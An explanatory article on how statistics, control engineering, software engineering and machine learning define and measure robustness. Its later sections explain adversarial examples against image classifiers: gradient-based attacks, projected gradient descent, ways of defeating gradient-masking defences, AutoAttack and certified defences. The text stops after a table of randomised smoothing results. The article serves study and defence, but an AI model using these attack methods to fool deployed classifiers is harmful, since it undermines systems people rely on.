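# Robustness of AI Systems: How Different Fields Define and Measure It, and Why It Is Hard to Achieve

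## Basic terms and the older meanings of robustness

In artificial intelligence, robustness is the ability of a system to keep working when conditions change. Researchers use the word for image classifiers that still recognise a blurred photograph, language models whose answers stay the same when a question is reworded, and software agents that can finish a task after the buttons on a website have moved. Fields differ on what must keep working, which changes count and how much loss of performance is acceptable.

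*A.I. Robustness* (Tocchetti, Corti and colleagues, 2025), a broad survey of the field, opens with two errors by Tesla's software. Full Self-Driving once identified the moon as a yellow traffic light, and Autopilot was fooled by stickers on the ground. Only the second error was caused by an attack, and much of the research on robustness is divided between attacks and errors that occur without one.

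### How developers train and test a model

In machine learning, a model is a program that calculates an output from an input using many adjustable numbers, called parameters. Developers train the model on a large collection of examples, the training data, often with the right answers attached. An automatic procedure adjusts the parameters until the model's outputs match the answers more often. Developers then try the model on test data, which they have kept out of training. The model's standard accuracy is the share of test examples it gets right when the test data are unaltered and come from the same source as the training data.

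Suppose a developer collects 10,000 photographs of streets in one city in summer, trains a model on 9,000 of them, and finds that it reads the traffic lights correctly in 980 of the remaining 1,000. Its standard accuracy is 98 per cent. The training and test photographs share a distribution, which is how often different kinds of cases occur in a body of data, so this figure is a good forecast of the model's accuracy on more summer photographs of the same city. It is hardly a forecast of how the model will do in a snowstorm, or with a low yellow moon at the end of the road, because the test set contains few or no such scenes. Researchers call a difference between the distribution in training and the distribution in use a distribution shift.

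A perturbation is a specified change to an input or to the conditions in which a system works, such as lowering the brightness of a picture by a third. Because the change is made to a particular case, a tester can compare the model's answers before and after it. With a distribution shift, the tester may have only two differing collections of data, with no matching cases to compare.

The tester must also choose between average-case and worst-case accuracy. Worst-case accuracy, also called robust accuracy, is the share of test cases that a model gets right under every change in a stated set. For example, a tester might make ten altered versions of each of 100 images. If a model misreads exactly one altered version of each image, it gets 900 of the 1,000 right, so its average-case accuracy is 90 per cent. Its worst-case accuracy is zero, because it reads no image correctly under all ten alterations.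 A different model that misreads every version of ten images and no version of the other ninety would score 90 per cent on both measures. The average is usually the better guide when nobody is choosing the changes to cause errors, as with changes in the weather. It is close to useless against an attacker who can try all ten alterations and use the one that works.

### The word in statistics, control and software

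Statisticians gave "robust" its first technical meaning. In 1947 George Box, then a statistics student, took a summer job at a chemical company's laboratory, where machines bent samples of rubber and plastic until they broke. The standard methods for comparing materials assumed that measurement errors were independent and followed the bell-shaped normal distribution. Box doubted this because a sample's breaking strength depends on its weakest link. In a 1953 paper he reported that tests comparing averages were far less sensitive to non-normal errors than tests comparing variances, which measure how widely the data spread. In *This Week's Citation Classic* (1982), he recalled this as the first paper to use "robust" for insensitivity to violated assumptions. Some statisticians ran a test on variances first, to check whether a test on averages would be safe. Box likened this to sending out a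 rowing boat to learn whether the weather would suit an ocean liner, since the test on variances was the more sensitive of the two.

Later work widened the concern from wrong assumptions about the shape of the errors to plain blunders in the data. According to Hampel (2001), in *Robust statistics*, gross errors typically make up between 1 and 10 per cent of routine scientific data, and a single outlier, if it lies far enough away, can ruin an analysis by least squares, the standard method of fitting. The arithmetic mean is the simplest case. Take the numbers 8, 9, 10, 11 and 12. Their mean is 10, and so is their median, the middle value. Now let someone misplace a decimal point and enter 120 for 12:

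| Data | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|
| 8, 9, 10, 11, 12 | 10 | 10 |
| 8, 9, 10, 11, 120 | 31.6 | 10 |
| 8, 9, 10, 11, 1,200 | 247.6 | 10 |

The bad number can shift the mean by any amount, but it does not move the median. With five values, the median stays within the range of the good ones even if two are wildly wrong, but a third could push it outside that range. Hampel measures this with the breakdown point, the largest fraction of arbitrary gross errors that a statistic tolerates before it becomes totally unreliable. The breakdown point is 0 for the mean and 1/2 for the median. It is a worst-case measure because the errors may take any value.

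Protection of this kind can make a method less efficient when its assumptions hold. Hampel compares two measures of spread, the mean deviation and the standard deviation. If errors are exactly normal, the mean deviation uses the data 12 per cent less efficiently. In 1960 the statistician John Tukey showed that tiny departures from normality are enough to reverse the ranking. Peter Huber, who built much of the mathematical theory, therefore wanted methods to meet three requirements at once, which Cook's web page *Robust statistics* lists. A method should be nearly optimal when its assumptions hold, small deviations from them should harm it only slightly, and somewhat larger ones should not cause a catastrophe.

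Even within statistics, the founders disagreed about what should be robust. According to Huber (2002), in *John W. Tukey's Contributions to Robust Statistics*, Tukey thought of robustness as a property of the procedure, achieved by trimming extreme observations or giving them less weight. Box wanted to leave the data alone and build a robust model. Box once reminded Tukey, not quite seriously, that he, Box, had invented the term and could define it as he pleased. In 1960 Tukey used "robustness" to mean that small changes in the underlying population hardly affect how an estimate behaves. He later preferred "resistance", meaning that small changes in the actual sample hardly affect the estimate's value. This distinction resembles the one between a distribution shift and a perturbation. In statistics, a theorem of Hampel's makes the two properties equivalent for most practical purposes.

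Control engineers worry about modelling errors instead. They design a controller, such as an autopilot or a thermostat, from a mathematical model of the machine it will control, and that model is always somewhat wrong. Tsitsiklis and Athans call a regulator, a type of controller, robust if it preserves its qualitative properties despite modelling errors. The property they name is the stability of the closed loop, which is the machine and controller working together.

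For example, suppose a machine drifts so that, without correction, its distance from the target position grows by 20 per cent at each time step. In the engineer's model, a command of one unit moves the machine by one unit. The controller therefore commands a move back of 1.2 times the current distance, which would remove the error in one step if the model were correct. If the real motor has *b* times the strength in the model, each step multiplies the error by 1.2 − 1.2*b*. At *b* = 1.5 the factor is −0.6, so the machine overshoots by less each time and settles. At *b* = 2 the factor is −1.2, so each overshoot is larger than the last. The loop is stable as long as *b* is between about 0.17 and 1.83. Engineers call such an allowance a gain margin, and a related measure, the phase margin, covers errors in timing.

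The controller performs considerably worse at *b* = 1.5 than it was designed to, but a control engineer would still call it robust because the machine settles. A machine-learning researcher who measures accuracy would record a drop in performance. The engineer is checking whether a yes-or-no property still holds, while the researcher is checking whether performance stays at the same level.

The standard definition of robustness in software engineering dates back to at least 1990 and comes from the IEEE, the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers. By this definition, a system or one of its parts is robust to the extent that it can "function correctly" when it receives invalid inputs or has to work under stressful conditions. This covers problems such as a date in a field meant for a price, or a server with no memory left, rather than a wrong model of the world. Hutchison and colleagues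 (2018) describe how engineers test for robustness by feeding a program inputs from known boundary, exceptional or invalid cases and looking for failures such as aborts. Such tests have found critical defects in operating systems and device drivers.

"Function correctly" is a high standard, and tests often require much less. According to the reference page *Robustness testing*, tests that bombard a program's interface usually count the program as robust if it does not crash or hang. Testers can therefore work without a list of right answers. An image classifier would easily pass such a test, because it accepts any grid of pixels of the right size and always returns some label. By this criterion, the software that identified the moon as a traffic light was robust.

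Systems engineering, the discipline of designing large systems as a whole, also has no single settled meaning for robustness. SEBoK's *Robustness (glossary)*, part of a reference work for the discipline, lists three definitions. One concerns resisting external demands without losing function, another concerns resisting degradation under adverse conditions, and the third is the IEEE's.

### What a survey of the AI literature found

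Tocchetti and colleagues wanted to learn how AI researchers use the term. They combined two words for the property ("robustness" and "robust"), three for the subject (such as "neural network") and 26 for the context (such as "reliability", "noise" or "human knowledge") into 156 search queries. In July 2022 they searched four bibliographic databases for work published since January 2012 and collected about 100,000 records.

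That total is a poor measure of the size of the field. In the 2022 preprint of the survey, Tocchetti and colleagues explain that they took at most 200 results per query. With 156 queries, they could collect at most 31,200 results from any one database, and two of the four databases came within a few hundred of that limit. The survey is therefore a sample of what search engines ranked highly.

Removing duplicates left 45,400 papers, and the date limit reduced them to 35,800. The team then read abstracts and excluded papers that needed specialist knowledge, for instance of healthcare, or that used "robustness" in a sense unrelated to machine learning, as in signal processing. This left about 1,800 papers. After filtering these by topic, the team analysed 560 and summarised 380 of them according to the preprint, or around 370 according to the published version. Tocchetti and colleagues published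 that version in *ACM Computing Surveys* in 2025, but the systematic search still ends in July 2022, before most research on today's language models and agents. The published version adds only a short passage on systems such as GPT-4.

They conclude that the notion of robustness is "ill-defined". They had already excluded uses from other disciplines, so the confusion they report is within machine learning itself. Different authors call the same condition "distribution shift", "out-of-distribution data" or "data outside the training set". Single terms also have several meanings. "Performance" means accuracy in one paper, running time in another and, in at least one, robustness itself. "Generalisation" sometimes means success on unseen test cases, and sometimes a small gap between a model's training and test errors.

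The survey distinguishes two main branches of robustness. Adversarial robustness is a model's ability to maintain its performance under attack, when someone deliberately alters the input to produce a wrong answer. Natural robustness is the ability to maintain performance when the input changes without anyone intending it, for instance through the noise a camera adds in poor light. The stickers in the Tesla example clearly belong to the first branch. The moon fits the second only loosely, because the survey describes natural robustness in terms of corrupted or altered images, and the picture of the moon was an uncorrupted image of an unusual scene.

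The wording refers to images because papers on computer vision greatly outnumber those from any other area in the collection. Tocchetti and colleagues suggest that perturbations are harder to define for other kinds of data, such as text, and that images offer more features to disturb and more ways to measure how far apart two inputs are. They also found much more work on artificial attacks than on natural changes, and warn that success against attacks may not carry over to real operating conditions. The literature up to 2022 is mostly about attacks on image classifiers, which limits its use as a guide to robustness in general.

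The weakest part of the survey is its general definition of robustness as "the insensitivity of a model's performance to miscalculations of its parameters". The phrase comes from *On Robustness*, a 2019 paper on human rationality by Nobandegani, da Silva Castanheira and colleagues. One of its main examples is the economist Harry Markowitz, who won a Nobel prize for a formula that divides money optimally among investments, but split his own retirement savings equally. The formula depends on estimates from past data. With fifty investments, it needs roughly 500 years of stock prices before it beats the equal split, which requires estimating only the number of options. *On Robustness* formally defines a model with parameter θ and performance *T*(θ) as robust to first order at a value θ₀ if the slope of *T* is zero there, so that a slight error in θ barely affects performance. Higher orders require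 further derivatives to be zero as well, and a looser variant requires the derivatives only to be small.

A parameter in that setting is an estimate of something in the world, like the return on a share, and the estimate can be wrong. The parameters of a trained neural network are the numbers that training produced, and a sticker on the road doesn't change them. The definition therefore doesn't cover attacks on the input, which are half of the survey's own division and the subject of much of the work it reviews. It could be stretched to cover distribution shift, because Nobandegani and colleagues count a changing environment among the sources of miscalculation, and parameters that suited last year's data may suit this year's badly. A few of the papers study errors in a network's parameters, but most alter the input or the data and measure what happens to accuracy. A definition that fits them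 all has to leave open what changes.

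## A general definition of robustness

The philosophers Freiesleben and Grote (2023) proposed, in *Beyond generalization*, a definition of robustness with four parts for the user to specify. The target is the thing that should stay stable, such as a model's accuracy. The modifier is the thing that changes, such as the machine that takes the pictures. The domain is the set of changes the target has to withstand, and the tolerance is how far the target may move. A target is robust to a modifier if no change in the domain moves it by more than the tolerance.

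They also give this as a formula:

for every *m* in *D*, *d*(*T*, *T* | do(*M* = *m*)) ≤ α

*T* is the target, *M* is the modifier, *D* is the domain, and *m* is one setting in that domain. The expression do(*M* = *m*) comes from the mathematics of causation and means that somebody sets the modifier to *m*. So *T* | do(*M* = *m*) is the target after the change, and the function *d* measures how far it is from *T*, the target before the change. The tolerance α is zero or larger.

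### One classifier, several verdicts

Suppose a hospital has a program that decides from a chest X-ray whether a patient has pneumonia. On test images from the scanner that supplied its training data, it is right for 92 per cent of patients. Engineers then try it on three other scanners. It is right for 90 per cent of patients on scanner A, 88 per cent on scanner B and 79 per cent on scanner C. If the target is accuracy and the modifier is the scanner, the changes are 2, 4 and 13 percentage points. Whether the program is robust depends on the other two blanks:

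| Tolerance | Domain: A | Domain: A and B | Domain: A, B and C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 points | robust | not robust | not robust |
| 5 points | robust | robust | not robust |
| 15 points | robust | robust | robust |

The program and its results are the same in every cell. Because the condition must hold for every *m*, one bad scanner is enough for a failure. An ordinary distance also counts improvements, so a scanner on which the program reached 99 per cent would break a tolerance of 5 points. A hospital that cares only about drops in performance has to choose a *d* that measures only those.

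The "do" also matters when the scanners have different patients. Suppose scanner C's hospital has older and sicker patients. Some of the 13 points may then be due to the patients, in which case moving scanner C to the first hospital would reduce accuracy by less than the table suggests. If the modifier is the scanner alone, the engineers need to test each scanner on comparable patients. If the modifier is the whole stream of cases the program receives in use, which Freiesleben and Grote treat as the most established modifier, the patients are part of the change and all 13 points count.

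*Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?* (2026) shows the effect of tolerance on language models that write out their reasoning before they answer. The researchers altered the reasoning partway through, had the model continue from there eight times, and counted the correct final answers. They called a model "at-least-once-robust" on a problem if at least one answer was correct, "majority-robust" if at least five were, and "all-robust" if all eight were. A model with five correct answers is therefore majority-robust but not all-robust. The researchers relied mainly on the majority rule because a single unlucky answer affects it less.

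### Choosing what should stay stable

Accuracy can hold steady while many individual answers change. Suppose 1,000 patients each have one X-ray on the original scanner and another on scanner A, and the program is right about 920 of them the first time and 900 the second. At least 20 patients must have received a different answer. As many as 180 could have, if the program corrected all 80 of its earlier mistakes and made 100 new ones. Accuracy falls by two points either way. If the target is instead that every patient's prediction stays the same, the program fails even on scanner A. A docter who follows one patient over several months, using whichever scanner is free, has good reason to prefer this stricter target.

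Stable predictions don't make a program useful. A program that labels every patient "healthy" is useless, but its predictions are perfectly stable on any scanner. Choosing accuracy as the target instead may not reveal the problem. If 8 per cent of patients have pneumonia, the program is right for 92 per cent of patients on every scanner. This matches the real program's best accuracy, and the useless program is more robust in both its predictions and its accuracy. The share of sick patients detected is more revealing because it is zero, but it is also perfectly stable. The user therefore has to choose a target worth preserving and also require a decent starting value.

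The formula contains no such requirement, since it compares the target only with its own earlier value. Freiesleben and Grote address this in their commentary, where they say that robustness is trivial when the modifier has no effect on the target, and that analysing it is worthwhile only once a model does well under its training conditions. They go too far when they call good performance under those conditions necessary for robustness, because the constant program can satisfy their definition without it. *Robust Processing and Learning* (2026), a survey aimed at wireless engineering, includes the requirement in its definition, which covers error both on and outside the training distribution.

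Stability can sometimes be a fault. Freiesleben and Grote mention saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that supposedly led a model to its answer. Researchers found that some of these maps hardly change when the model does, so users can learn little about any particular model from them. *What Do Learned Models Measure?* (2026) makes the related point that models trained separately for the same task can agree with one another and still be inaccurate, and that models with equally low error can treat the same input differently.

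### Do the different kinds share a structure?

Freiesleben and Grote consider three explanations for why machine-learning researchers use "robustness" in so many ways. They accept the first, that people have different purposes. For example, the maker of a self-driving car worries about attackers, while an epidemiologist worries that publishing a forecast will change how people behave and make the forecast wrong. They reject the other two explanations, that the word covers phenomena with no shared structure and that robustness is reducible to another concept, such as generalisation.

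They argue against "no shared structure" on the grounds that the four blanks fit every kind of robustness they examine. The definition does apply to much more than accuracy. *Robust Counterfactual Explanations in Machine Learning* (2024) surveys work on explanations of the form "you would have got the loan if your income had been £3,000 higher". If the bank retrains its model slightly, an applicant who has since earned the extra money may still be refused. Here the target is the promised decision, the modifier is the model, and the domain is the set of small updates. The definition also fits older uses of the word. For a control engineer, the target is whether the machine settles, the modifier is the strength of its motor, and the domain is the range of strengths the engineer must allow for.

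The definition succeeds largely because it requires so little. Almost any claim that one thing stays the same while another varies has a target and a modifier, including the claim that a bridge will stand in a high wind. The argument shows that the uses have a common form, but not that the failures have a common cause or that fixing one will help with another. *Connecting Algorithmic Fairness to Quality Dimensions in Machine Learning in Official Statistics* (2024) finds that different communities' understandings of robustness "overlap only a little", which is compatible with the definition because two communities can fill in all four blanks differently.

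In *Fixing Foundational Concepts in Machine Learning*, Grote and Huang make a more modest case for a shared meaning. They accept that some variety in a concept is useful and may even help a research community take up new ideas. But they worry that one team will call a model robust and another will deny it, without either noticing that they tested different things. The four blanks are well suited to preventing this misunderstanding.

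Even the common form is open to dispute, because "for every *m* in *D*" is only one way to set the condition. Hornischer (2026), in *Robustness and trustworthiness in AI*, who takes the 2023 definition as a starting point, compares three:

- Uniform robustness uses one fixed margin for all inputs. No change smaller than that margin may alter the model's answer.
- Non-uniform robustness requires only that each input has some margin, however small.
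- Probabilistic robustness requires the answer to hold with more than a set probability, say 70 per cent, when nearby inputs are likelier to come up than distant ones.

Hornischer considers the uniform version too strong, partly because of a theorem about what it rules out, and the non-uniform version too weak. A typical neural network computes a score that changes continuously with the pixels. If a classifier outputs "stop sign" whenever its score is above 0.9, a small enough change to any image it labels this way will leave the score above 0.9. Under the non-uniform version, every classifier of this type would therefore count as robust in recognising stop signs, however badly trained it was. Hornischer considers the probabilistic version a promising start.

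Pichler and Tagliaferri (2026), in *Robust Classification in ML*, nevertheless build a logic on the non-uniform idea. They call a classification robust if it holds throughout some neighbourhood of the input, without setting a numerical threshold for what counts as near. To avoid Hornischer's objection, they would derive the neighbourhoods from people's judgements about which cases matter. For example, a modeller might insist that the system recognise clear stop signs robustly but tolerate mistakes about parking signs. The modeller therefore still has to choose the neighbourhoods, even though the definition contains no number.

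### Generalisation, extrapolation and uncertainty

A model generalises, in the usual sense, if it makes few errors on new cases from the distribution it was trained on. The X-ray program generalises well, since it is right on 92 per cent of unseen images from its own scanner, but it isn't robust to a move to scanner C if the tolerance is 5 percentage points. A program that was right for 55 per cent of patients on all four scanners would be robust by the formula but would generalise badly.

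Some researchers use "out-of-distribution generalisation" for good performance on new kinds of data, which is much closer to robustness. Freiesleben and Grote object that the phrase leaves open which distributions count and how large a drop in performance is acceptable. This objection is weak because a user could specify both, as users of their own definition must. Their better argument is that generalisation concerns only performance, while robustness can also have a prediction or an explanation as its target. When the target is accuracy, robustness and out-of-distribution generalisation are hard to tell apart.

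Safety engineers have a reason to treat robustness as part of generalisation. *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (2025) argues that failures on disturbed or abnormal inputs come from a poor specification of the conditions in which the system will work. If the developers had included scanner C from the start, its errors would have been part of the generalisation error. The paper proposes splitting that error into a part due to lack of robustness and a remainder. But an overall error rate can hide poor performance in a rare condition. If 5 per cent of patients go through scanner C, its extra 13 points of error add only 0.65 of a point to the total. *Rethinking Robustness in Machine Learning* (Carvalho and colleagues, 2025) argues that measuring robustness by accuracy lacks a theoretical justification, and proposes a measure based on a theory called posterior agreement.

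A mathematical result also seems to support reducibility. In *Robustness and Generalization*, Xu and Mannor (2012) proved that a weak form of robustness is necessary and sufficient for generalisation. They call a learning method robust if its error on a test case is close to its error on a similar training case. This definition fits the four blanks, but it compares training cases with similar test cases and does not cover a new scanner. *Gentle Local Robustness Implies Generalization* shows that existing error bounds from this approach are uninformative for even the best possible classifier when the classes overlap, as when some X-rays of sick and healthy patients look the same.

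Robustness may still depend on competence in practice. *Robustness as an Emergent Property of Task Performance* (Ashury-Tahan, Gera and colleagues, 2026) found a strong correlation between how well language models do a task and how consistently they answer equivalent versions of a question. It concludes that robustness is mostly a by-product of mastering the task. Some of this correlation is inevitable, because two sets of mostly correct answers must mostly agree. A model that answers 99 per cent of questions correctly in each of two wordings can give different answers to at most 2 per cent of them. At 60 per cent correct, it could differ on as many as 80 per cent. Agreement is guaranteed to be high only when accuracy is high under both conditions, so a high score under one condition doesn't guarantee robustness.

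Extrapolation means predicting for cases outside the range of the training data, while the relation between inputs and correct answers stays the same. Suppose a model learns from exposures of one to five seconds that an image's brightness is proportional to exposure time. If it predicts correctly for a ten-second exposure, it extrapolates. If the hospital then installs a detector half as sensitive, the model will predict twice the true brightness, even for a three-second exposure. The model extrapolates but isn't robust to a change of detector. Conversely, the X-ray program might keep its accuracy on a new scanner with the usual adult patients but fail on infants, whom the training data did not include.

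Uncertainty estimation weights each possible condition by how likely it is. Suppose 49 per cent of future patients will use scanner A, 49 per cent scanner B and 2 per cent scanner C. The expected accuracy is then 88.8 per cent, only about three points below the original figure. The robustness test ignores how rare scanner C is, so the program still fails at a tolerance of 5 points. Hornischer's probabilistic version differs less from uncertainty estimation, because it also gives more weight to likely conditions.

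A program can also have robust accuracy or good uncertainty estimates without having both. If it reported 79 per cent confidence in each answer on scanner C, its uncertainty estimates would be good even though its accuracy had dropped. If it reported 99 per cent confidence in each answer on scanner A, where it is right 90 per cent of the time, its accuracy would be robust but its uncertainty estimates would be poor. Freiesleben and Grote recommend using robustness mainly to judge a whole model, and uncertainty estimates to decide whether to trust a particular answer.

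### Who fills in the blanks

One objection to this definition is that it leaves all the difficult decisions to its user. Tamponi, Prunkl and colleagues (2025), writing about European AI law in *Lost in Vagueness*, object that general definitions of robustness don't specify which changes matter, which aspects of performance should stay stable, or how stable they should be. They agree with Freiesleben and Grote that robustness depends on context, and suggest that the use case, the data and the type of model should guide these choices. For a shoplifting detector, for instance, the share of thieves it catches may matter more than the share of its alarms that are correct. Technical work often specifies only some of these details. *Sustainability of Open-Source Machine Learning Robustness Assessment Tools* (2026) defines robustness as reliable predictive performance under "specified changes" in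 the input, so the changes and the tolerance still have to be chosen for each test.

Freiesleben and Grote reply that no single domain could suit everyone. They cite the "no free lunch" theorems, mathematical results which imply that every model's performance drops under some conditions. No useful model could meet a definition that required robustness to everything. A single tolerance couldn't suit every use either, because a program that supports doctors needs a much tighter one than a filter for emails from fraudulent academic publishers.

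This explains why the choices are open but gives little help in making them. *Reliability in Machine Learning*, by Grote, Genin and Sullivan, goes a little further. It restates the definition so that the domain covers the changes one can reasonably expect in the context, and the tolerance is set by how much harm errors would do. If the hospital has ordered scanner C, that scanner belongs in the domain. The drop to 79 per cent means 130 more wrong answers per 1,000 patients, and the hospital can weigh the harm from them before it sets a limit. The paper also describes the philosopher Stefan Buijsman's proposal for deciding when an output comes from a reliable process. Buijsman requires reliability only in a range of similar circumstances, but the range must be wide enough to show that the link between input and output is not accidental. This sets a minimum range for the domain, though someone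 still has to decide which circumstances are similar.

These rules are reasonable, but applying them takes judgement, and a developer can abuse them. A developer who drops scanner C from the list after seeing the 79 per cent result can truthfully call the program robust to within 5 points. The definition cannot prevent this, but it does require the developer to state the list, so a hospital that owns scanner C can see that its scanner is missing.

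## Robustness to deliberate small changes of the input

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered, usually very slightly, so that a model gets it wrong. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) introduced the term in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. They took images that a network labelled correctly and searched for the smallest change that would produce a wrong label of their choice. They found one for every image they tried, and the altered images were hard to tell from the originals. One network labelled every altered photograph in a randomly chosen set as an ostrich.

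Random noise does far less damage than deliberate changes. Szegedy and colleagues added noise to handwritten digits until people could hardly read them, and a network still labelled 51 per cent of them correctly. Deliberate changes about one-sixteenth as large caused every digit to be mislabelled. Between 2 and 87 per cent of the deliberately altered digits, depending on the pair of networks, also fooled a network of a different design, so an attacker may not need access to the network they want to fool.

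### How to measure a small change

A computer stores an image as a list of numbers that give the brightness of each pixel in each colour, here on a scale from 0 to 1. Suppose someone adds 0.03 to one of these numbers and 0.04 to another. The size of this change depends on the distance used, and Tocchetti and colleagues describe three common ones:

| Distance | What it measures | Size of this change |
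|---|---|---|
| L0 | how many numbers changed | 2 |
| L2 | ordinary straight-line distance | √(0.03² + 0.04²) = 0.05 |
| L-infinity | the largest change to any one number | 0.04 |

A sticker on a road sign changes a few pixels by a lot, so the change is small in L0, which counts the changed pixels, and large in L-infinity, which measures the largest change to any pixel. A faint haze over the whole scene changes nearly every pixel slightly, so it is large in L0 and small in L-infinity.

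The tester picks a distance measure and a limit, ε (epsilon). The set of allowed changes, *S*, contains every change δ of size ε or less. A common test uses CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny pictures in ten classes such as frogs and trucks, with an L-infinity limit of 8/255. Brightness values in the original files run from 0 to 255, so an attacker may change every value in the picture by up to 8, about 3 per cent of the range.

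A model *f* is robust on an image *x* with the correct label *y* if

*f*(*x* + δ) = *y* for every δ in *S*

and its robust accuracy is the share of test images for which this holds. In the terms of the general definition, the target is a correct label on each image, the domain is *S* and the tolerance is zero. *S* includes the option of changing nothing, so an image that the model already misreads counts as a failure. With ten equally common classes, a classifier that always answers "frog" therefore scores only 10 per cent.

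### How tiny changes add up

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, showed that even a very simple model can have this weakness. A linear classifier, for example, multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results. Suppose one has 1,000 inputs, each with a weight of 0.01 or −0.01, and answers "cat" if the total is above zero. A picture scores 0.2. An attacker lowers every input that has a positive weight by 0.03 and raises every input that has a negative weight by 0.03. Each change reduces the score by 0.01 × 0.03 = 0.0003, so all 1,000 changes reduce it by 0.3, to −0.1, and the classifier no longer answers "cat".

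In general, the score can shift by ε times the average size of the weights times the number of inputs. With 100 inputs, the same attack would shift the score by only 0.03, which is harmless here. Random changes of the same size are harmless even with 1,000 inputs, because their upward and downward effects mostly cancel, typically leaving a total shift of about 0.01.

Goodfellow and colleagues argued that neural networks share this weakness because they respond almost linearly to small changes in the input. They used the gradient, which shows how quickly the model's error rises or falls as each input value changes, and shifted every value by ε in the direction that increases the error. On handwritten digits, the network misclassified 89.4 per cent of the altered images. Including such images in training reduced the figure to 17.9 per cent, while training on images with random noise of the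 same size left it between 86 and 91 per cent.

The linear argument is sound for linear models but doubtful for deep networks. Many deep networks consist of many linear pieces joined together. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) found that the path from an image to its adversarial version crosses many of these pieces, and typically more than a path in a random direction does. This contradicts the assumption that the network is linear around each image.

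### Training against the worst allowed change

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, turned training on altered images into a precise objective:

min over θ of the average over (*x*, *y*) of [ max over δ in *S* of *L*(θ, *x* + δ, *y*) ]

Here θ stands for the model's parameters, and the loss *L* is a number that grows as the model's answer gets worse. The inner part is the attacker's problem of finding the allowed change to a given image that raises the loss most. The outer part is the developer's problem of finding parameters that keep the loss low even when the attacker does this.

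In practice, a program alternates between altering training images and adjusting the model's parameters. It alters an image with an attack called projected gradient descent, which starts from a random allowed change, calculates the gradient of the loss, and moves every pixel a small step in the direction that increases the loss. Any pixel that has gone past the limit is moved back to it. After several such steps, the program adjusts the parameters so that the model does better on the altered image. With the usual ten attack steps, each training step takes about nine times as much computation as an ordinary one.

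If the maximum loss were close to zero for every image, no allowed change would fool the model. But the program only finds a large loss, and *S* may contain a larger one. Mądry and colleagues looked for one by restarting the attack from 100,000 random points around each of several images. The attack kept reaching losses of similar size, which is decent evidence that gradient methods won't do much better but doesn't show whether other methods would. Their best CIFAR-10 model was 46 per cent accurate under attack.

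### Failed attacks and broken defences

The 46 per cent is only an upper bound on robust accuracy. Suppose a tester attacks a model on 1,000 images and the model mislabels 400. Its robust accuracy is then at most 60 per cent, and a better attack might lower that bound. To get a lower bound, the tester needs certificates, which are mathematical proofs that no allowed change to a particular image alters its label. If 350 of the correctly labelled images have certificates, the robust accuracy is between 35 and 60 per cent. *A Survey of Neural Network Robustness Assessment in Image Recognition* (Wang, Ai and colleagues, 2024) uses the same division, with verification for lower bounds and adversarial testing for upper bounds.

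Researchers who test their own defence have little reason to find the strongest attack on it, and many upper bounds have turned out far too high. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine defences from that year's International Conference on Learning Representations, a leading machine-learning conference. All nine were supposed to withstand an attacker with full knowledge of the model, but none came with a proof. Seven worked mainly by making the gradient useless to the attacker.

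For example, suppose a defence rounds every brightness value to the nearest tenth before the network receives the image. A very small change usually doesn't alter the rounded value, so the gradient is zero and doesn't show the attack how to change the image, even though adversarial examples still exist. Athalye and colleagues got around this kind of defence by running the image through it as normal but calculating the gradient as if the rounding step did nothing. For defences that added randomness, they averaged the gradient over many random draws.

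Athalye and colleagues completely broke six of the seven defences and partly broke the seventh, using only changes within the limits that each defence's designers had set. Four of the seven fell to 0 per cent accuracy when tested on their own. The training method of Mądry and colleagues, one of the other two defences, kept 47 per cent accuracy. Athalye and colleagues also listed signs of a faulty test. For instance, an attack must be broken if it fails even with no limit on the changes, because an attacker could then replace the whole picture.

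*Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) introduced AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks that need no tuning, to keep defenders from choosing the attacks used to test their own models. Two are versions of projected gradient descent that adjust their own step size, and another, Square Attack, uses no gradients. Multiplying all of a model's scores by 1,000 leaves the model's decisions unchanged, but with the usual loss it can make the model so confident that the computer rounds the gradient to zero. One of the new attacks avoids this by using a loss that such rescaling doesn't affect.

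Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack, a fixed set of attacks, on more than 50 models from 35 papers. In all but two cases, accuracy was lower than the published figure, and for 13 models the gap was more than 10 per cent. They recommend AutoAttack as a minimum test for new defences, which may still have weaknesses that it misses.

Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues set up RobustBench, a public ranking, so that researchers could compare defences on equal terms (*RobustBench*, 2020). AutoAttack became its standard test. According to *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022), the ranking also lists the best known accuracy for each defence beside the AutoAttack result, which matters when somebody finds a stronger attack on a particular model.

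### Certificates from randomised smoothing

Exact proofs are too slow for large networks. Randomised smoothing avoids the problem by replacing the original classifier with a vote, whose stability is easier to prove. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, worked out the largest guarantee it can give for changes measured in L2. The procedure for one image is:

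1. Make 100 copies of the image, add random bell-curve noise with standard deviation σ to every value, and let the original classifier label each copy. The most common label is the candidate answer.
2. Make 100,000 fresh noisy copies and count how many receive that label.
3. From the count, calculate a cautious lower limit *p* on the probability that a noisy copy receives it.
4. If *p* is above one half, certify the answer within the radius *R* = σ × Φ⁻¹(*p*). Otherwise give no answer.

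Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the bell curve. If *p* is 97.7 per cent, Φ⁻¹(*p*) is 2, and with σ = 0.25 the certified radius is 0.5.

The noisy copies form a cloud around the image, so an attacker who moves the image also moves the cloud. The worst arrangement compatible with a 97.7 per cent vote is a flat boundary two standard deviations from the centre, with the wrong label everywhere beyond it. In that case, the attacker has to move the centre to the boundary, a distance of 2 × 0.25 = 0.5, before the wrong label gets half the votes. The argument holds without any assumptions about the network, so it applies to networks of any size.

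Cohen and colleagues tested the method on 500 images from ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes:

| L2 radius | Correct and certified | Correct without attack |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 49% | 67% |
| 1.0 | 37% | 57% |
| 2.0 | 19% | 57% |
| 3.0 | 12% | 44% |

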